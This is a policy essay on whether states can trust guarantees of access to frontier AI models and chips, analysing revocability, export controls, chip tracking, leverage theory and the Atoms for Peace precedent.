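# Guaranteed access to frontier AI for other states, and the problem that access can be withdrawn

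## What access to frontier AI consists of and how it can be withdrawn

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In 2026 only companies in the United States and China have the capital, energy, chips and staff to build such models, and the American companies lead. That lead worries both allied and rival governments. A country whose firms and agencies use weaker AI may lose markets and find its networks harder to defend. The leader may also use its position to extract concessions on matters unrelated to AI. A government that expects this has reason to race the leader or look for another supplier, and the leader would usually prefer that it did neither.

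An access guarantee is a commitment by one state to let another use frontier models, or the computing power to run them, on stated terms for a stated time. The supplier state is the one whose companies or laws control the models or chips, and the recipient state is the foreign state that relies on them. Many likely recipients are middle powers, states with real economic or military weight that do not build their own frontier models. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance after a June 2026 workshop it held with the Carnegie Endowment, raises the idea that the United States might offer assured access in exchange for commitments on safety and security. The first obstacle it lists is that many governments do not currently regard the United States as a credible long-term partner.

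Their doubt concerns revocability, the supplier's practical ability to end access whatever it has promised. A cut-off occurs when a supplier or its government actually ends or suspends access. If a supplier can cut the recipient off without losing anything, its guarantee offers little assurance beyond its current willingness to provide access.

A guarantee differs from an ordinary sale because a government makes the promise. When a ministry in Lisbon or Jakarta buys a subscription from an American company, the company owes it a service for as long as the contract runs, but the American government owes it nothing and may order the company to stop. Aid does come from a government, but that government decides each year whether to continue it, and the recipient has no claim if it doesn't. A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy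 of the weights and enough chips can then run the model, which is called an open-weight model. Publication is the least revocable form of access because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. However, criminals and rivals can download the weights too, and publishing one model doesn't commit the developer to publishing the next.

### The layers of access

A government can have some kinds of access without others. With API access, it uses a model over the internet while the model stays on the provider's machines. It may host a data centre that a foreign company builds and runs. It may hold a model's weights itself, or own the chips and choose what to run on them. Over time, all of these kinds of access depend on later model versions, software updates, repairs and spare parts.

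| What the recipient has | Who can stop it | By what act | How fast it hurts (rough estimate) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The provider, or the supplier state by an order to the provider | Closing accounts, blocking a country, retiring or throttling a model | Hours | Answers already received; software that can work with another model |
| A foreign-run data centre on its soil | The operator, or the supplier state by an order to the operator | Ending the service, deleting the weights or withholding the keys to them | Hours to days | The building, the power supply, perhaps the chips |
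| Model weights | Nobody, as far as the copy itself goes | Refusing the next version | Months | A working model of fixed ability, given chips to run it |
| Its own chips | The supplier state or the chipmaker, for new deliveries | Refusing licences or orders; attaching conditions to use | Months to years | Installed chips, until they fail or become outdated |
| Later versions, repairs and spare parts | The developer, the chipmaker or the supplier state | Withholding updates, parts and technicians | Slowly at first, then as equipment fails | Whatever still works |

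API access is the easiest kind to obtain and also to lose. The TRT World opinion article *No longer a fable, not a myth either* notes that the provider mediates, monitors and rate-limits the connection and can revoke it. The provider's government can also force it to cut off access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to two models of the American developer Anthropic. Access is lost for commercial reasons more often than for political ones, though the political risk gets more attention. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that AI developers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and range of models, and that a customer can rarely enforce the precise conditions of access. A ministry can therefore lose the model it built its software around because the developer changed its product line.

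A provider can also withhold its best model from a customer without cutting off access to older ones. In *Cut Off*, written after Anthropic had limited a model with strong hacking abilities to a few selected companies in April 2026, Leicht expects this to become normal. He predicts that a new frontier model will go first to the American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American firms, and then to customers who pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it some months after its development, often inside a restricted product and without enough capacity to use it well.

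A foreign-run data centre on the recipient's soil is more secure than API access in one respect, because the recipient controls the land and the electricity. Leicht proposes that recipients use this control by offering cheap power in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier models. If the company then broke the contract, the recipient could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. The company would therefore lose money by withdrawing access, but it could still do so just as quickly, because the operator loads the model onto the machines and can remove it. If the weights are encrypted and the keys are held abroad, a government that seizes the site gets the chips but not a usable model.

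According to TRT World's article, a recipient that holds a model's weights can run the model without the provider, remove its safety layers, retrain it, or build it into military or intelligence systems. These capabilities are why a recipient would want a copy and why a supplier would hesitate to provide one. Once the copy runs on machines the recipient controls, the supplier cannot switch it off and can only decline to send the successor.

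American law on exporting model weights has loosened, at least formally. An export control is a law that lets a government forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 imposed one on the weights of advanced models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The repeal gives recipients limited assurance, because five months earlier the government had restricted two models by a directive to a single company, without relying on a standing list of controlled weights that recipients could have checked beforehand.

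### Chips after delivery

A state that owns its chips can keep using them without a provider's goodwill, but it still depends on the supplier state for new ones. In the United States, the Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November 2026 it used that power on countries with which Washington has no dispute. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has an American parent company and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with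 an exception for certain preapproved companies. The stated concern is that chips sold to these countries end up in China.

Companies also restrict supply on their own initiative. After a large American smuggling indictment, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, withdrew approval from half of the Asian firms it had preapproved as buyers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A law-abiding data centre in Malaysia could do nothing about either decision.

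The November rule also applies to chips that have already been delivered. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that give companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power in the American rules. Exporters need a licence to supply such a centre. If a foreign data centre later begins to provide that access using chips it already has, its owner or operator must get authorisation from BIS. Centres that were already providing it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

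The rule targets Chinese users, and an owner with no such customers may never notice it. But the precedent matters more for an access guarantee, because the rule changed the conditions on chips the owner had already bought. Its legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and that it had backed a bill in Congress, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority to regulate such services. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also now holds that an older control on supplying chips "for" Chinese companies has always covered data centres where such a company is the main remote user, and it advises firms that broke the control under a narrower reading to report themselves. A recipient that negotiates fixed terms would therefore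 need to ask who can later decide how they are interpreted.

None of this switches off a chip, so an owner who defies the rule keeps a working data centre but risks prosecution and the loss of future deliveries. Losing deliveries is a serious threat because the equipment ages quickly, but the effect would be slow.

Servicing gives a supplier state similar control over equipment that has already been sold. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would restrict the machines that Dutch and Japanese firms sell to Chinese chip factories. Its drafters first planned to bar those firms from maintaining machines already installed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the later text instead requires American permission. This makes little difference to a factory that needs regular maintenance, because Washington could still refuse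 permission. The bill concerns China and chipmaking, but the same method would work on any complex machine that its owner cannot repair alone, including AI servers.

### Tracking chips and disabling them from afar

Governments that buy American chips often ask whether someone in the United States could turn the chips off. On the public evidence, location checks exist and are spreading. Remotely disabling AI chips for political reasons remains possible, but nobody has documented a case of it.

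The location checks come from Nvidia's own software, a monitoring tool that was optional when the company introduced it in 2025. Nvidia described it as a program that the customer installs, which reports each chip's temperature, power use and errors but cannot change how the chip runs. According to Infobae, the software estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with known servers. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, because signals have a top speed, but a slow reply proves less, because congestion also causes delay. By default, the customer does not have to share the location with Nvidia or the American government.

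Nvidia's tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, began as optional but has become compulsory for some buyers. In early November 2026 Nvidia made enrolment compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be official partners, a status that brings preferential access to chips. On 30 November it announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The tool is meant to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia also continues to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

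Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but it was not yet law. The text is looser than the word "tracking" suggests. In the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), periodic on-site audits would suffice, and the department would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether the signal-based option would work. Their trade association publicly called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him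 privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster concedes that they never put this in writing.

The provisions that Eastland and Rehman describe deal only with a chip's location and diversion, which is separate from stopping it from working. Remote disabling is technically possible. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, explains that a maker would build the switch into firmware, software or licensing, so that a chip that detects a breach refuses to start, blocks certain tasks or locks itself into a restricted mode. Sharma also writes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it disabled chips in the field over an export-control violation. Nvidia denies that its chips contain any such feature, and argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches.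 No Spyware* that a kill switch would be a single point of failure for hackers to exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American government project whose backdoor turned out to have fundamental flaws.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, since foreign customers would avoid a chip that Washington could disable. But the argument about hackers is sound, and an American government that relied on the same chips would have reason to accept it. The software is the more practical concern for a recipient, because a tool that only reads data today could do more after an update, and a customer who must run the tool to keep buying chips would find it hard to refuse the update. Nvidia plans to publish the source code of the part that customers install, which would at least let them see such a change.

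### Worse terms, throttled supply and cut-off

Leicht describes three levels of risk for importers of AI and warns governments against buying protection from one while they remain exposed to another.

The mildest case is that the supplier gradually exploits its customer, by raising prices or leaving the full-strength model out of next year's contract. Large buyers of business software know this problem, and the usual remedy is to avoid lock-in. If the recipient can move its applications to another provider's model, the first provider has to compete.

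Throttled supply is more serious and has no close parallel in software. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no extra cost, so it gains nothing by holding back. But every answer from an AI model uses chip time that could serve someone else. When chips are scarce, a provider has a motive to slow down foreign customers to favour domestic ones, free up chips for its own next training run, or keep prices up. Leicht compares this to OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. He notes that exporters can blame constraints outside the contract, whether or not they are real, which makes throttling the hardest of his risks for a guarantee to cover. A cut-off is public and undeniable, but customers whose queue grows longer each month can't tell whether the cause is a real shortage or an undisclosed instruction to slow them down. Spreading demand over several providers helps, as does owning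 enough chips to run essential services, though Leicht concedes that this is costly.

He compares a full cut-off to Russia's reduction of gas deliveries to Europe in 2022. He considers it unlikely, because it would ruin the supplier state's reputation and its companies' foreign business for a long time, but he does not think a recipient can rule it out. He thinks that preparing completely, with a national model on national chips, would bankrupt most countries before a cut-off happened. He instead suggests partial preparation, with secure data centres for defence and other critical uses and a somewhat weaker model from a developer in a friendly country.

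Each layer of access protects against only some of these risks. A state that owns plenty of chips has little to fear from throttling, but if it has no copy of a frontier model's weights, a cut-off would leave it with only the models that anyone can download. A state that has the weights but no chips would keep the model but depend on others for the computing power to run it. API contracts with several rival American companies protect well against high prices but hardly at all against a US government order, which would apply to all of the companies at once.

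### Why nobody can stockpile AI

Countries that fear an interruption of fuel supplies store fuel. Stored uranium will yield as much heat in five years as it does today, even if a neighbour has found something better by then. The obvious equivalent for AI is to store a copy of a frontier model for use if the supplier withdraws access. Storing the model's answers instead wouldn't work, because nobody knows what questions will come up next year. The copy would keep working but fall behind other countries' models as those improved, and a worked example with assumed figures gives an idea of how fast.

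Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the best current model scores 150 on a similar index, the frontier rises by one point a month from then on, and the best open-weight models trail it by four months.

A recipient gets the weights of that best model and nothing afterwards. If the frontier rises by *r* points a month and open-weight models lag it by *L* months, then after *t* months the frontier stands at 150 + *rt* and the best open-weight model at 150 + *r*(*t* − *L*). The open-weight model catches up with the recipient's copy when *t* = *L*, whatever the value of *r*. With the assumed lag, the recipient's head start over users of open-weight models, perhaps obtained in exchange for a trade concession, lasts four months. After a year the copy is 12 points behind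 the frontier and 8 points behind the best open-weight model, which anyone with enough rented chips can run.

The result depends on the assumed lag of four months, which may be too short. Leicht puts the lag at six to nine months for "fast followers" such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If free models trail by that much, they match the stored copy after six to nine months instead of four, and lead it by 3 to 6 points at the end of the year.

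Real progress is less regular than in the example. An index of this kind measures performance on tests, and a one-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work done or number of attacks repelled. Developers of open models can tune them to well-known tests, which would make the lag in everyday use longer than the measured one. A single average also hides differences between fields, and a recipient may care about only one, such as finding flaws in software. The lag could also change. Leicht doubts that Chinese developers will keep publishing strong models once other countries rely on them, and American developers have trouble earning money from models they give away. If both stopped, a stored copy would keep its lead over free models indefinitely but fall further behind the frontier.

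How much a model's ageing matters depends on its use. A tax office can still sort letters in 2028 with a 2025 model, but a bank that defends its network with the same model faces attackers who have upgraded. The Stanford memo describes deciding which uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI as a critical and often unresolved choice. A government that has not made this choice cannot tell how useful a stored copy would be. For uses that need the frontier, a guarantee has to cover both today's model and its successors, which cannot be handed over in advance because they do not exist yet.

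## When dependence reassures and when it gives the supplier leverage

A guarantee of access to future AI models is worth only as much as the recipient's belief that the supplier will honour it. Economists and political scientists have argued about such beliefs since the 1940s, mostly in relation to grain, oil and bank transfers. Some hold that dependence keeps states on good terms, and others that it gives one state leverage over another. Much of the dispute depends on a few quantities that negotiators can estimate and partly change.

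### How gains from trade become power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade adds to a country's power. What he called the supply effect is the strength a country gains by importing things it needs, such as fuel for its army. The influence effect is the power it gains over its trading partners because a sovereign government can stop the trade and the partners would suffer if it did.

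An access guarantee gives the recipient the supply effect and the supplier the influence effect. The two are hard to separate, because a recipient that is cut off loses its gains from the trade and also bears the cost of adjusting. A more generous offer therefore gives the supplier more influence, even if the supplier has no plan to use it. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s bought a large share of the exports of small countries in south-eastern Europe, sometimes above world prices. Germany could have managed without trading with Bulgaria, but Bulgaria could not have found another buyer of that size. Hirschman thought ordinary trade could create the same dependence without the overpayment.

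He expected influence to grow with how long and painful the adjustment would be, and with the strength of the groups in the partner country that depend on the trade and will lobby to keep it. Both conditions could easily hold for AI. A hospital that has rebuilt its scheduling around one model might need months to move to another, and local firms that resell the model would press their government to settle any quarrel with the supplier. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in an article on interest.co.nz, gives the stockpiling of rare earths as a current example of the supply effect. Stockpiling works poorly as a defence for AI models.

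Liu and Yang (2025) test Hirschman's theory statistically in *International Power*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They estimate how much political power countries can get from threatening to disrupt trade, though the test was not designed with AI in mind. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The finding about the United States should reassure countries that buy American soybeans more than countries that rely on American frontier models, because far fewer sellers could replace the models.

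### Chokepoints and the power to watch

The number of alternative sellers is central to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). The paper argues that global networks for money and information tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

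Their main example is SWIFT, the system through which banks send one another payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT. The founders had escaped dependence on a single company but had built a chokepoint for governments, since the United States and its European allies, when they agreed, could cut a country's banks off from the system. Farrell and Newman think the oil market, by contrast, has too many sellers to offer a single point of control.

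Frontier AI looks more like SWIFT than like oil. To cut other countries off, though, a state needs both a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States had no institutions for forcing its internet companies to do this. For AI, it has since found a way through export-control law, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) identifies as the basis of the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

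The panopticon effect gets less attention in discussions of guaranteed access, although API access exposes recipients to it. A foreign ministry that uses a model on an American company's servers sends its drafts and questions there. Farrell and Newman describe how the American government could use its PRISM programme to compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. A supplier could keep a promise of uninterrupted access and still learn a great deal about the recipient's plans.

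### Expected access matters more than present access

Theorists of international relations disagree about whether dependence makes a state cautious or hostile. Liberals hold that trading partners keep the peace because they would lose so much by fighting. Realists reply that a state which depends on others feels insecure and may fight to end its dependence. Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014), argues that each side is right under different conditions. According to a reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, the deciding variable is what a state expects of future trade and investment. Leaders who expect trade to continue want peace to keep benefiting from it. If they expect to lose access to materials and markets, they have more reason to start a crisis while they are still strong.

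Applied to AI, the argument implies that two countries with the same access today may behave in opposite ways if they have different expectations about future access. One expects to receive each new model for ten years, so it closes its expensive national programme. The other uses the same models but has watched the supplier change its export rules several times, so it hoards chips and pays for a substitute. A country with no access might still behave calmly if it firmly expected access next year. A rival that was pessimistic about its future access could even become more inclined to take preventive action.

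Hu (2021), in a review for a Chinese strategy journal, points out that Copeland assumes states seek security above other aims such as welfare. His theory therefore fits a defence ministry better than a government that mainly wants cheaper public services. Such a government may accept a fair risk of losing access if the savings are large. The political scientist Erik Gartzke objects that Copeland's emphasis on future trade adds little, because any argument about what a state would lose by fighting is already about losses it anticipates. Gartzke may be right that the emphasis isn't new, but his objection makes no difference to an access guarantee, because on either account the recipient acts on the access it expects to have.

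### Why a sincere promise may not be believed

A supplier might try to improve those expectations by promising continued access. James Fearon explained why that can fail in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). He asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides may prefer a bargain to a fight, but one of them will later have a reason to break the bargain and nobody can stop it.

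The problem is worst when the bargain itself shifts power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some minor islands to the Soviet Union, apparently because doing so would have left it less able to resist the next demand. A country that gives up its own AI programme in return for access takes a similar risk. Its researchers find other jobs, its ministries build their software around the foreign model, and after three years the supplier can demand more than it could at the start. Because the recipient can foresee this, it may turn down a deal that would benefit both countries if the terms held. It may do so even when the government offering the deal is sincere, because a later government will be tempted to demand more.

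In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling noted that a promisor can make its promises believable by accepting a penalty for breaking them. A company benefits from its legal "right" to be sued, for example, because nobody would lend money to a firm that no court could hold to its word. A state that guarantees access is not bound in this way unless it arranges to be, since it can usually change its own law.

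Schelling also saw that a threat needs a promise attached to it. An order to stop or be shot works only if the person expects not to be shot after stopping. The political scientist Reid Pauly builds a theory on this point in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He reports that strong states get their way only about a third of the time when they make threats, and he argues that many of the failures occur because the target expects punishment even if it complies. Pauly calls this problem the assurance dilemma. The steps a state takes to make its threat more believable and more severe also weaken its assurance that the target can avoid the punishment, as he explains in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*.

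In the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly distinguishes a coercer's assurance from the reassurance given to rivals and allies. Reassuring a rival means convincing it that you intend no harm, and reassuring an ally means convincing it that you will come to its aid. A coercer does intend harm, and must convince the target that the harm will stop if it gives in. An access guarantee starts as friendly reassurance. Once the supplier hints that access depends on a United Nations vote or a trade concession, the recipient has to judge a coercer's assurance instead.

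Pauly's argument implies that a government gains less leverage than it might expect from making AI access easy to revoke. A fast, well-tested way to cut foreigners off makes its threats more believable, but it also makes recipients more afraid that they will be cut off even if they comply, perhaps over some other quarrel. That fear weakens the reassurance and gives recipients less reason to concede anything.

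### An illustrative model of the recipient's choice

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. The figures are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Access is worth *V* to the recipient over the length of an agreement. Its own alternative, such as a domestic model or an open-weight one, is worth *A*. If the supplier cuts it off, the recipient loses *V* and suffers additional harm *D*, because by then it has let the alternative lapse and its services stop working. The probability of a cut-off during the agreement is *p*. The recipient accepts if

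(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* > *A*,

which is the same as

*p* < (*V* − *A*) / (*V* + *D*).

The right-hand side of the second formula is the highest risk of a cut-off that the recipient will tolerate. The last column of the table shows this as a yearly risk for a five-year agreement, assuming that the risk is the same every year and that the recipient loses the whole value if it is cut off at any point.

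| Case | *V* | *A* | *D* | Highest tolerable *p* | Per year over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm from a cut-off | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 4.4% |
| Severe harm | 10 | 4 | 50 | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| Moderate harm, better alternative | 10 | 7 | 20 | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| Small harm, thanks to a working fallback | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.40 | 9.7% |

A recipient that would suffer severe harm from a cut-off should refuse the deal if it expects one more often than about once in fifty years. Few governments could honestly promise that their successors would stay below that rate. If a fallback keeps essential services running, the same recipient can accept four times the risk of a cut-off over the life of the agreement.

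Offering a better model may not overcome the recipient's doubts. A higher *V* raises the tolerable risk, but Hirschman's point was that benefit and vulnerability grow together. Suppose that the harm is always twice the value of access, because a more useful model is used in more services. The highest tolerable risk is then (*V* − *A*) / 3*V*, which is 0.20 when *V* is 10 and 0.32 when *V* is 100. It stays below one third however good the model becomes.

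With the same numbers, the supplier gains leverage after signing. Before signing, the recipient would pay at most *V* − *A*, or 6, for access, since it could otherwise use its alternative. Once it has adapted, refusing to pay would take it from 10 to −20, so it will pay up to 30 if it is sure that refusing means a cut-off and that paying prevents one. This is a simple case of Fearon's commitment problem, and it explains why the recipient would want the terms fixed before it adapts.

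Pauly's dilemma lowers the most the recipient will concede. If the recipient thinks there is an even chance that the supplier will cut it off after it concedes, conceding is worth only half as much, and it will concede at most 15. The supplier would therefore have more leverage if the recipient trusted it to keep access open after a concession.

### When a threat to cut access is credible

A supplier's threat to cut off access is credible when the supplier would gain more by carrying it out than it would lose through lower revenue, a damaged reputation and retaliation. The gain has to come from something other than the concession it asked for, because a supplier carries out a threat only after the recipient has refused. The cut-off might keep a dangerous capability from an adversary, free scarce chips for customers at home, or convince other recipients that the next threat is serious.

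Suppose the supplier state stands to gain 12, but a cut-off would make it lose 2 in revenue, 5 in reputation and 3 through retaliation. The total loss is 10, which is less than the gain, so the threat is credible. If the recipient could double the retaliation, the loss would rise to 13 and the threat would become a bluff. Retaliation might come from Europe, Japan and South Korea, which, according to Brookings, supply the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory on which the American AI industry depends. Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because doing so might provoke a confrontation, but describes the mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides.

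When a government orders a cut-off, the AI company loses the customer and the government gets any political benefit. The government may care about the company's revenue because of taxes, jobs or lobbying, but it will rarely care as much as the company does. So even a developer's sincere assurance that it wants to keep its foreign customers may be little help in predicting what its government will do.

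In the model, the design of a guarantee can change three quantities: how likely a cut-off is, how much it would harm the recipient, and how much the supplier would lose by it.

Legal limits on when a government may intervene would directly reduce the chance of a cut-off, provided the government can't easily set them aside. Raising the supplier's cost, for instance with a penalty paid in advance into an account abroad, also reduces the chance, but only if the supplier weighs costs before acting. A penalty won't deter an official who believes a model is about to help terrorists build a weapon.

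Reducing the harm a cut-off would cause helps the recipient whatever the reason for the cut-off, even if nobody planned it. It also weakens the motive for political cut-offs, because a recipient that would suffer little will make few concessions under threat. For the same reason, a supplier that hoped for influence may lose interest in offering the guarantee, so its reaction to a request for fallbacks is some evidence of why it wanted to offer the guarantee.

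### Do suppliers behave better or worse as dependence grows?

The optimistic view is that suppliers will mostly restrain themselves. AI companies have spent heavily on data centres and want foreign customers to help pay for them. A government that cuts off one country also frightens all the others, which is why Leicht considers a full cut-off unlikely.

American policy towards the internet gives this view some historical support. Farrell and Newman found that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations largely refrained from using American internet companies to put political pressure on other countries, partly because they lacked the institutions to do it and partly because they believed an open internet served American values and business. But the United States also used its position to collect foreign communications on a vast scale, and offered its allies some limits only after Edward Snowden's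 disclosures in 2013 forced it to. Concern for reputation seems to have restrained conduct that customers could see much more than conduct they could not, so it may do little to stop a supplier from throttling access in ways customers can't easily detect.

Customers also leave when a supplier overuses its position. After the United States initially decided to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, Farrell and Newman write, China's government began seriously reconsidering its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Western threats to remove Russia from SWIFT led Russia to take an interest in other payment systems. But China and Russia are large powers with unusual means and motives to find substitutes. Farrell and Newman expect networks to resist change in the short to medium term, because a user who leaves without the others gives up the benefits of the hub. If a cut-off will take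 ten years to drive customers away, that loss may not deter a leader who faces an election in two years.

The pessimistic view starts from that delay. In the model, the most the recipient will concede rises from 6 to 30 as it adapts, though the product's quality stays the same. Brookings fears that Europe could spend years debating its own AI projects only to find American and Chinese platforms too embedded to replace. Some governments already act as if they shared this fear. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, describes how such states delay commitments and keep ties to both the United States and China, partly to avoid irreversible lock-in. Their caution shows that a supplier's good intentions have not been enough to win their commitment, though it doesn't prove that suppliers would exploit them.

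Hirschman came to doubt that dependence only deepens. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he criticised his earlier work for overlooking a difference in attention. The relationship matters far more to the weaker country, which therefore gives it more attention and works harder to escape it. This argument is plausible for AI only while open-weight models stay close enough to the frontier for a determined government to move many of its services to them.

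Some future evidence would help decide between the two views. The optimists' case would be stronger if long-standing, heavily dependent customers kept getting the same prices, models and response times as new customers who could still leave, or if a supplier that cut off one country then lost business in others and accepted binding limits to win it back. The pessimists' case would be stronger if terms worsened as a country did a larger share of its work on foreign models, or if suppliers began to demand concessions on tariffs or military bases in return for renewing access. It would also support the pessimists if a supplier cut off one country and kept its other customers, especially if those customers had tried to leave and found it too expensive.

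A long period without cut-offs would be weaker evidence of a supplier's restraint than it appears. If a recipient gives in to a threat, the supplier doesn't need to cut off access, and the recipient has every reason to keep its concession quiet. Good behaviour in the first years also fits both views, because a supplier will treat new customers well whether it cares about its reputation or is waiting for them to become dependent.

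## Atoms for Peace and the interruption of American fuel supply

The record of supplier conduct is longer for nuclear fuel than for AI. In the 1950s the United States began offering other governments reactors and fuel in exchange for limits on their use. The offer lasted long enough for customers to build power stations that ran only on enriched uranium, nearly all of which came from the United States. In the 1970s the United States first ran out of capacity to promise more fuel, then changed the conditions on fuel it had already promised.

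### Britain loses American cooperation and regains it

Britain, an American ally, was the first country to lose access to American nuclear information. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would keep collaborating after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*, the act gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear technology and fuel and left the two countries unable to share nuclear information.

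Britain then built its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb on 3 October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Congress amended the Act in 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July that took effect a month later.

Showing that it could manage without access may have helped Britain regain it. The timing fits, and by 1958 Britain had knowledge of its own to trade. But some Americans had wanted to restore cooperation anyway. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, defence officials and politicians shared President Eisenhower's view that the 1946 Act had been a mistake. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also made the American government keener to pool research with allies.

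### What the United States offered and what it asked for

Despite American secrecy, several countries without nuclear weapons had nuclear research programmes by the early 1950s, according to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979), a history of the fuel trade written at MIT for the Department of Energy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower called instead for countries to cooperate on nuclear power, with the United States and others supplying fuel and know-how. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* (Hatz) describes the plan as a grand bargain in which countries accepted oversight and limits on weapons work in return for peaceful technology. It was also a Cold War strategy to strengthen American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

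A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 relaxed the secrecy rules, and the United States signed 22 bilateral agreements in 1955 alone. These dealt mostly with research at first, and later with power reactors and their fuel. The United States usually required inspections. It also kept the right to approve any transfer to a third country and any reprocessing, the chemical treatment that separates plutonium from used fuel. Because plutonium can be used in a reactor or a bomb, the United States could also buy a customer's surplus plutonium or decide where it was stored.

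The fuel itself made customers dependent. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The light-water reactors that American companies sold need 2 to 4 per cent, and a bomb needs more than 90 per cent. (Hatz points out that AI has no such obvious line between civilian and weapons-grade material.) Raising the percentage, called enrichment, required enormous plants. The United States had built them for its weapons programme and now had spare capacity. By the end of the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric had sold 19 power reactors abroad, by Neff and Jacoby's count. Countries could avoid this dependence by buying reactors of the British, French or Canadian types, which ran on natural uranium, but most buyers preferred the American design.

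Eisenhower wanted an international body to hold and distribute nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, largely never took on that role. Some governments were reluctant to entrust their nuclear future to a multilateral body, and some members of Congress feared losing influence. The agency became mainly an inspector and did not own a fuel bank until decades later. The American government therefore kept control over supply, which it could use as leverage.

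The Soviet Union opposed the plan at first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in 1954 that it would spread material that countries could use in bombs, which was a fair technical point. Moscow nevertheless joined the IAEA and began helping its own allies. It went further with China, promising in 1957 to provide a sample atomic bomb, but withdrew the promise in 1959 as relations worsened. China continued alone and tested a bomb in 1964.

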